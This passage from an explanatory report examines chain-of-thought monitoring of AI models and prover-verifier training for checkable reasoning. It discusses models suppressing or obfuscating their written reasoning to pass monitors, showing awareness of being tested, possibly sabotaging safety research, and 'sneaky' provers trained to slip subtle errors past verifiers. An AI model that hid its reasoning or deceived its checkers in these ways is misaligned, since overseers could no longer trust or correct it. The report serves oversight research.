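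Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some performance. Korbak and colleagues are less absolute. They accept that rewarding good reasoning steps can make thoughts less faithful, but say it might also make a model reason more safely and could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Research involves many such tasks, so completely banning these rewards could deprive overseers of help where they most need it.

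### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company says that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, but they must detect them from the model's actions. A separate live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run. People can therefore act on what they read in the model's reasoning, as long as it doesn't affect the reward.

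The guidelines describe what OpenAI considers best practice, and they don't cover models in use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have proved that its training is safe.

Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several cases that Anthropic disclosed. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, and it went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's chains of thought in far fewer attempts, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains of thought had also been exposed. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misaligned AI systems under control, argues that Anthropic should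 have reworked its process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

OpenAI made the same mistake with some of its recent models and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis and considers the evidence against large damage moderately strong. Showing graders the reasoning matters only to the extent that it changed their scores, so these accidents may have done little harm. But they show that a company can intend to follow the rule and unknowingly break it for months. Outsiders could not find out unless the company told them.

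Training still puts some indirect pressure on a model's thoughts when graders can't see them, because the same network writes both the thoughts and the answer, and training that changes one can change the other. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a test in which a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector. The model lost reward for using the word "detector" in its final answer, but not in its thoughts. The researchers report that penalties of this kind can change the chain of thought too.

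Korbak and colleagues mention two slower routes. People who rate a model's answers may also see its thoughts and prefer some to others, which influences their ratings and therefore later training. Developers may also read the thoughts to find loopholes in their tests, close them and train again. No single run trains the chain of thought directly, but over many runs the cheating that remains is whatever nobody saw in the text. OpenBrain's search for a model whose thoughts look aligned has the same problem.

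For similar reasons, the paper makes no recommendation on whether companies should let the public read their models' thoughts. Users could report problems that a company missed, but the company would also have a reason to train its model not to write embarrassing thoughts.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Reasoning text may be of little use even if it exists and nobody has trained the model to make it look nice. Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work, and propose what developers should disclose about each.

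| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and hard reasoning needs it | Reasoning moves into vectors | Access to the raw text and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The language drifts into shorthand or code | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model rationalizes, or hides its reasoning in or behind the text | Results of several faithfulness tests |
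| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the model evades it | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| Reading the thoughts adds something to watching actions | The thoughts are too thin, or actions reveal as much | Detection rates with and without the thoughts |

The order matters because a failure near the top makes the rest less informative. A model that did its hard thinking in vectors could still get a perfect legibility score for the few sentences it wrote. Davies and Bearman ask for architecture details partly because seeing that a chain of thought is still there could otherwise give people a false sense of security.

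Models' reasoning may already be getting harder to read. OpenAI's report on a case of misaligned agent activity placed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' own thoughts, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Such thoughts can still be useful for monitoring. OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

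Davies and Bearman chose their disclosures by scoring 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how informative each is and how easily an outsider could verify it. The original version's first author assigned the scores, the second reviewed them, and about ten other researchers commented. The list therefore reflects expert judgement more than measurement, and Davies and Bearman say that close rankings should not count for much.

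A comparison of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose found that all three fully report how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring, but only part of what the other four conditions require. The companies define terms such as legibility and faithfulness differently and mostly test their own models in private, so nobody can use the results to rank them.

The five conditions concern detecting harmful behaviour. A model could satisfy all of them and still reason badly about which experiment to run, and the monitor would not flag it.

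### What developers reported about their 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a current model. It reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Much of the decrease comes from Astra writing less. Its thoughts are shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty, so they leave out evidence a monitor needs. The difference in monitorability mostly disappears when both models write at length.

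Astra also depends less on written reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, it can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate number, with no room to reason in the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this with competition mathematics. The 50% time horizon for problems solved in a single pass was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, so the institute warns that its estimate for Astra could be too high.

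OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but the model can still reason without writing when it has a chain of thought. It can do half an hour's worth of competition mathematics before writing anything, and what it then writes need not reflect that work. Much of the reasoning behind a research plan might also go unwritten, although the comparison is loose because competition problems are much tidier than research decisions.

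OpenAI asked three models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. The two older models reasoned about the answer in their chains of thought anyway. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no long calculation, so none of the models needed to write out their reasoning. The older models did so because of a tendency that Astra could suppress on request.

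Across thousands of instructions about how to write their chains of thought, with chains of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Researchers call the ability to follow these instructions controllability. Controllability is a bad sign for oversight, though a model that has it won't necessarily use it to deceive. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour that took little reasoning, but it couldn't disguise reasoning that it needed to write out. The serial-depth argument predicts this limit, which still seems to hold.

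OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose. It is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's thoughts, so the model apparently became harder to monitor even though the company followed its own rule. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to work without a chain of thought. Keeping graders away from the thoughts may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't stop a model from learning to reason without text.

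Another explanation, suggested in press reports, is that Astra uses a looped transformer, similar in principle to the model that Geiping and colleagues built, which would let it do more reasoning before each token. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that on the day The Information published its report, OpenAI said vaguely that it would deploy the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. A loop could explain the jump in single-pass mathematics, but so could better training. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, but that statement doesn't cover the wider range of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

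People can still read most of what Astra does write. The UK institute found Astra's style more compressed than earlier models', with more unclear phrases, and saw early signs that legibility declines over a long task. Outside users get summaries of the thoughts instead of the originals, and in the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests show that the model follows security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 programming tasks with each model, its monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A better-behaved model needs less watching, but these tests also rely partly on the chain of thought. Researchers read it to see whether a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Astra's chain of thought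 suggested this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra writes down less of its reasoning, the true figure could be higher.

Watching a model's actions can compensate for some of this, since destructive actions usually look destructive, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. But it helps less with research, where OpenAI warns that people could hardly tell from a model's actions whether it was deliberately sabotaging AI safety work or just not very good at it. Agent-4 does this in AI 2027, and its overseers would most need readable thoughts to catch that kind of sabotage.

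Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which calls monitoring "more challenging compared to past models" but describes the thoughts as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Argon's chains of thought are no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's of the same length.

Anthropic raised concerns like OpenAI's in its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, its most powerful class of model. It found Mythos 5.1 slightly more controllable than the earlier Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Anthropic also keeps finding thoughts that don't match what the model is doing in its internal audits, though less often in more powerful models.

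None of these companies benefits from admitting that its newest model is harder to monitor, which makes the admissions more believable. But only OpenAI has reported a large drop, and only in one generation of models. The next few releases should show whether Astra was unusual or other companies' models will also stop needing text as they become more capable.

### Limits tied to monitorability

OpenAI now treats declining monitorability as a reason to slow down. In the Astra card, it says it will accept further degradation only up to a limit, which it doesn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it has held back because it needed more time to meet its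 safety standards.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building systems beyond certain capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

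OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model reaches a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. There is also no agreed test for monitorability, since companies measure it in different ways.

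Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan to require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show first that its model remains as easy to monitor. Such a rule would address the incentive problem more directly than publicity does. Astra's results brought OpenAI a lot of criticism, but it still released the model.

OpenAI is also looking for ways to monitor models without relying on text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The system card mentions monitoring a model's internal activity and training models to confess. If these methods work, they could warn an overseer that a model is lying or deliberately doing bad work. But they wouldn't give him an argument he could follow, so he would still need another way to check whether the research is sound.

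## Training a strong model to convince a weaker checker only when it is right

An overseer who can't rely on a model's thoughts can ask it for a finished argument he can check, and a developer can train the model to write such arguments. The training method borrows from computational complexity theory, where researchers have studied how someone with little computing power can learn the truth from someone with a lot of it who may be lying.

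### Proofs from an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so if she gets twenty right, he can be almost certain that the colours differ even though he can't see the difference himself.

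A proof system of this kind must be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a game could train one neural network to convince another only when it is right. The verifier network earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover network sends it messages and earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the verifier can rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

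The order in which the players commit to a strategy matters a great deal. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much noise that people can't tell what is true. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses its strategy, it can choose to give the right answer and never learns to check anything. If both commit at the same time, a good proof system is a stable outcome, but the verifier ignoring the prover is also stable, because neither player can establish useful communication alone.

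The method works when the verifier commits to a checking rule before it sees the question or the prover's argument. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the complete and sound proof systems, provided that one exists within the players' abilities. In the training recipe example, the overseer would announce in advance that he rejects any comparison in which the old recipe had less tuning than the new one. The system would then have to run a fair comparison to get his approval, however eloquent its argument.

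The game was tested on two small tasks. In one, the verifier saw part of a ten-by-ten image of red and blue squares and had to decide whether the image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The prover saw the whole image and sent a location, and the verifier learned to check that location itself. When there was no such plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier still answered no. In the other task, the verifier had to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, from a message alone, and the prover could send one particular message only if the digit was 1. The verifier learned to answer "1" only when it received that message.

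High accuracy in training could still be misleading, because a verifier might learn to recognize what Anil and colleagues call a "tell", a pattern in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. To rule this out, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then adjusted the messages directly to make them as convincing as possible. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. A verifier trained with an always-cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attack.

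Both tasks had an easy built-in check that the verifier only had to discover. The researchers left problems with no known check to future work, but an overseer of new research would mostly face such problems.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game for language models. Their prover writes a worked solution that ends in an answer, and the verifier scores how likely that answer is to be right. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a right answer when it plays the helpful role and of a wrong answer when it plays the sneaky role.

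Write x for a problem, h(x) for the helpful prover's solution and s(x) for the sneaky prover's. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the known right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Their definitions are then:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover s in the class H and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

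Completeness is now a stronger requirement than it was in the ball game, because the helpful prover has to solve every problem as well as convince the verifier. Soundness is weaker, because it only covers provers in H, the family of models with the same size, architecture and training method as the helpful prover, and so doesn't cover a stronger model.

The verifier tries to maximize

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

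where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. With the usual choice of penalty, a verifier that scores a correct solution at 0.9 loses about 0.1 points, and one that scores an incorrect solution at 0.9 loses about 2.3. Half of its test consists of solutions from the helpful prover and half of solutions from the sneaky one.

The prover tries to maximize

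R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

where r(v, q) is the reward for a solution with score v, and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role. A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The reward has to satisfy two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is.
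- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

A simple rule that meets both conditions gives a reward of v for a solution that fits the prover's role and −1 for any other. Under this rule, the helpful prover can't gain from a persuasive mistake and has an incentive to write correct solutions in a way the verifier can follow.

Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies when the verifier commits first and the prover then responds as well as it can, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. According to the theorem, the outcomes that neither player has reason to change are exactly those in which completeness and soundness hold.

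The proof shows that whenever one of the properties fails, a player could do better by changing its strategy. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by giving a correct solution. If the verifier rejects a correct solution from the helpful prover, it incurs a penalty it could avoid. If an incorrect solution would fool the verifier, the sneaky prover could do better by switching to it. So none of these failures can occur in an outcome where no player can gain by changing strategy.

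These replacements are possible because the theorem assumes that H contains every possible rule for assigning solutions to problems. A real language model can't change one answer and leave all the others exactly as they were, because the same parameters produce them all. The assumption also makes soundness much harder to satisfy, because any text is the output of some rule in H. The verifier must therefore reject every wrong solution that anyone could write down, including those no actual model would find.

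The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available. A verifier so limited that it had to give every solution the same score would settle on 0.5. Neither player could then do better by changing strategy, yet the verifier would be useless as a check. The theorem therefore describes success if a weak verifier is capable of it, but doesn't establish whether one is. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the theory's assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find the right outcome. They look instead for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that a limited set of attacks rarely fools.

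### One round of training

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. The researchers lightly trained both models on mathematical text, including solutions written by people. They then added 100,000 machine-generated problems to an existing set of grade-school problems and gave each model half of the total, so that the two never trained on the same problem.

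Each round begins by training the verifier. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier compares pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct one a higher score. If it gives the correct solution a 1 and the incorrect one a 0, the formula converts this difference to 73% confidence in the right order, and training widens the gap.

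Then the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it by reinforcement learning. Each time, the prover gets a problem and one of the two roles, chosen at random. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, on the pretext that this will help a student. The prover writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and a program checks the final answers.

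The reward that worked best departs from the theory. The researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution above the average gets that difference as its reward if it fits the role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. The table applies this rule to an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 0.75.

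| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong and careless | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a lower reward for a correct but muddled solution than for a wrong but plausible one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the condition that a solution fitting the role must always get a higher reward, to train the prover to prioritize convincing the verifier above all else.

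The researchers also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, giving the verifier's score to solutions that fit the role and −2 to all others. It did worse than the reward in the table. The two roles quickly developed different styles, which a verifier can tell apart without checking any arithmetic. The researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution, and it could do so throughout training with this reward. With the reward in the table, it could tell the roles apart almost perfectly in the early rounds but did no better than chance by the last, so the verifier could no longer rely on style and had to look at the mathematics.

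At the end of each round, the researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their original state, so only the data carries over to the next round. The next verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky role has to find new ones. Over successive rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to produce wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones.

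### How the sneaky solutions changed

In one of OpenAI's sample problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

A sneaky solution from the first round correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then claims that 5 × 9 = 36. A reader could catch this without having seen the problem, because the multiplication is false. The sneaky solution from the third round restates the problem accurately, then gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the reader has to go back to the problem and notice that the first 5 should have been a 3.

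A research memo can fail in the same way. If the baseline score in the training recipe example came from a different test, the overseer could confirm the two-point gain (63 − 61) and approve a meaningless comparison.

To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion still got a very low rating, but the average rating rose, so the errors took up less of the text. Some early sneaky solutions that scored well were absurd. For a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after Alex sells 60% of them, the model wrote that "women who sell lemonade often have lots of family members" and never reached the correct answer, 48.

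The errors in the later examples vary in how hard they are to spot, though. In one example from the third round, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet a gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. Few people would catch that at a glance. But another high-scoring solution from the same stage treats November as having 11 days and gives 70 ÷ 75 as 16.67. Most adults would spot at least the first mistake. The small verifier doesn't miss the same errors a person would, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a human overseer.

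### What time-limited people could check

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training against a small model also helps people judge solutions. They recruited 75 judges and gave them 45 seconds per solution to decide whether the whole solution was valid. The judges had no calculator or scratch paper and never learned whether they had been right. Each worked for at most four hours and saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers dropped four judges who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments.

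The most important comparison is with the prover trained only for correct answers. During training, it began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible. People had reliably told the initial model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They judged the correctness-only model's solutions more slowly and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. They did worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check would have been most useful.

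The helpful prover avoided this. Over the rounds, people judged its solutions more quickly and accurately, and by the end they did as well as they had with the initial model. It also got better at solving problems, but only by about half as much as with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost improvement the legibility tax.

The paper plots the judges' accuracy and times in charts without stating the values, so the table gives the direction of each result.

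| Model | Accuracy at mathematics | People's accuracy as judges | People's time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | Lowest of the first three | High | Short |
| Correctness-only | Highest | Nearly twice as many errors | Longer |
| Helpful prover, last round | About half the gain of correctness-only | Same as for the initial model | Shorter than in earlier rounds |
| Sneaky prover | Low, by design | Fairly high at first, then falling (pilot study) | Not reported |

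The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot study with ten judges, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They caught fewer flaws in later rounds. Practice should have helped them and fatigue could have hurt them, so the study can't show how much of the decline came from subtler flaws. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

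The incorrect solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's unintended mistakes, so the study shows that people can find errors in the work of a model that is trying to be right. An overseer would also worry about a model that is trying to deceive them, but the only evidence on that comes from the pilot, where people tended to do worse as training went on. The small verifier got harder to fool because each round added the newest deceptive solutions to its training, but the people received no such training.

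The same network played both the helpful prover and the deceptive one, and only its instructions changed between roles. Training taught it both to explain correct solutions clearly and to hide errors, so a developer who released the helpful prover would release both skills.

### How weak the checker can be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes. Verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation gave similar results. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense about "useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

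The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed the results at both extremes, but they suspect that the settings weren't the cause. A very weak verifier may be unable to check a solution at all, and a verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. If they are right, the method works only within a range of gaps between prover and verifier. We don't know where a human overseer falls in that range, and the position would change with every new model.

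The verifiers became more robust. The researchers attacked them with new provers that played only the sneaky role, including one whose reward was the verifier's score. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

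Passing these tests shows that a way to fool the verifier would take a lot of training to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in its class. A laboratory could still use such a verifier, as long as nobody later gives the prover that much training against it.

They also tested a version without roles, in which the prover got a higher reward simply for being more convincing. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people in the pilot study did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This version is the closest to ordinary training on human approval. If this result holds up, it suggests that rewarding correctness separately from persuasion is important to the method.

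### From grade-school mathematics to research

The experiment used one set of problems, GSM8K, and added to it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* describes the set's 8,500 problems as taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and suggests that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Given a few minutes, any of the 75 judges could presumably have solved a problem without help, so they needed a clear explanation because their time was limited. An overseer of superhuman research might be unable to find the answer even in a month, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether a clear explanation would be enough in that case.

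The initial model, which had learned to write from human examples, already produced solutions that were easy for humans to judge. The helpful prover's final solutions were about as easy to judge, so the method preserved the model's existing legibility, while training only for correctness reduced it. For research that no human has done before, there may be no human examples to learn from.

The training depends on known answers too. A program has to grade every solution to teach the verifier and to decide whether the prover has fulfilled its role. A laboratory could build a set of research questions it has already settled, such as old training recipes with known full-scale results, and hope that a model trained on them will also make checkable arguments about open questions. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied subjects might produce this transfer, but they trained on only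 one subject and didn't test it. They expect the method to be less relevant where answers are too expensive to collect, as they are for many decisions about what to study next.

Some judgments can't be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how they know. An experienced researcher's suspicion of a result may be partly like this. If so, a model that has to justify everything to a weaker reader would have to leave out its best hunches or invent reasons for them.

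*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) is one of several papers that take prover-verifier games beyond arithmetic. It places Anil and colleagues' game in a broader framework that allows more than one prover, and adds new ways for the players to interact. Hammond and Adam-Day tested these on a small problem about whether two graphs have the same structure and on a task in which language models check computer code. Code is closer to AI researchers' daily work, and a verifier that can ask follow-up questions should be able to learn more than one that reads a single solution. But whether a program is correct still has a definite answer, and a correct program can carry out an experiment that wasn't worth doing.

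Amit and colleagues' Self-Proving Models (2025) give a stronger guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that their verifier is written by hand rather than trained. It is a fixed procedure that the model has to satisfy each time it answers a question. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, so the guarantee doesn't weaken if the model is stronger or more dishonest. The model's success rate in proving its correct answers, by contrast, is only an average over a range of questions.

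A verifier's average error rate can hide a weakness that a prover could exploit. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect solutions seems reliable as long as the errors are accidental, but a prover that learns which 1% it accepts could fool it every time. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers have only been shown to withstand particular attacks from one class of models, so a developer would have to test them again for each new generation. Self-Proving Models avoid the problem, but only for questions where someone can specify in advance exactly what counts as a proof, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim like "this is the most promising experiment to run next".

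The classical theory also treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but people get tired, skim, and skip steps that look routine. A proof system that is sound in theory could therefore fail with human readers, and a model trained against such readers could learn which steps they skip.

Even a perfect verifier would certify only the answer, because the grading program in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment checks only the last line. Suppose the prover writes that Shawna is five times as old as Aliya, so she is 15, and that her father is three times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The prover has swapped the two ratios, and Shawna is actually 9, but her father's age is the answer and it is right, so the program marks the solution correct. If the solution also convinces the verifier, the helpful prover earns a reward. Anyone who used the solution to find Shawna's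 age would get it wrong. An overseer might likewise approve a good plan for a bad reason, and then apply that reason to the next plan.

A checkable solution also does not show how the model found its answer. Because the prover's chain of thought doubled as its solution, this training put the kind of pressure on the model's thoughts that Baker and colleagues advised against. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could make a model better at hiding its intentions. They suggest letting the model think freely and training a second model to turn the result into a readable proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this approach with a separate translator. The overseer could then check the proof for errors and search the original reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

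## What legibility costs in accuracy, computation and time

A developer that insists on readable or checkable reasoning may have to accept less accurate answers, pay for more computation, or wait while people read it. If these drawbacks become too great, the developer may drop the requirement.

AI safety researchers call such a cost a tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is the drop in a model's scores compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the labour and computing power used to align the model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the resulting delay. Leike later co-wrote the paper by Kirchner and colleagues that named the legibility tax. Their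 checkable model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to match an unaligned model's score. If the aligned model has to attempt every problem twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. This puts accuracy and computation on one scale, but it assumes that someone can tell which answer is better, so an overseer who can't judge research plans gains little from a second plan.

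### What a single language cost DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek had to make a model's reasoning more readable. DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, with outcome-based reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a simple layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

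For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English and 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth one point, writing a tenth of the reasoning in Chinese lowers the reward by 0.1 points, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

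DeepSeek trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without this reward. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The full-size model's scores at successive stages show a larger temporary loss.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
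|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek attributes the early drop in reasoning scores to the small number of examples. Further training made up for the drop on the AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions, while programming scores improved throughout. Each stage changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much readability alone affected the scores.

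The language reward is also a crude measure of legibility. It counts words, so fluent English nonsense would receive the full reward. The small loss comes from keeping to one language, and producing reasoning that a weaker reader can check may cause a larger one.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. In the original prover-verifier game, one prover has to both find the right answer and convince a weak verifier. Kim and Lee train a solver only for correctness, freeze it, and train a second model to translate its solutions into a form the verifier can check.

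The translator also has a helpful and a sneaky role. Write s for the solver's solution to problem x, τ(s) for the honest translation and τ′(s, y) for the sneaky one, where y is the right answer, which the sneaky translator sees so that it can avoid it. The translator tries to maximize

R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, τ(s)), f(s, τ(s)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), 1 − c(x, τ′(s, y)))]

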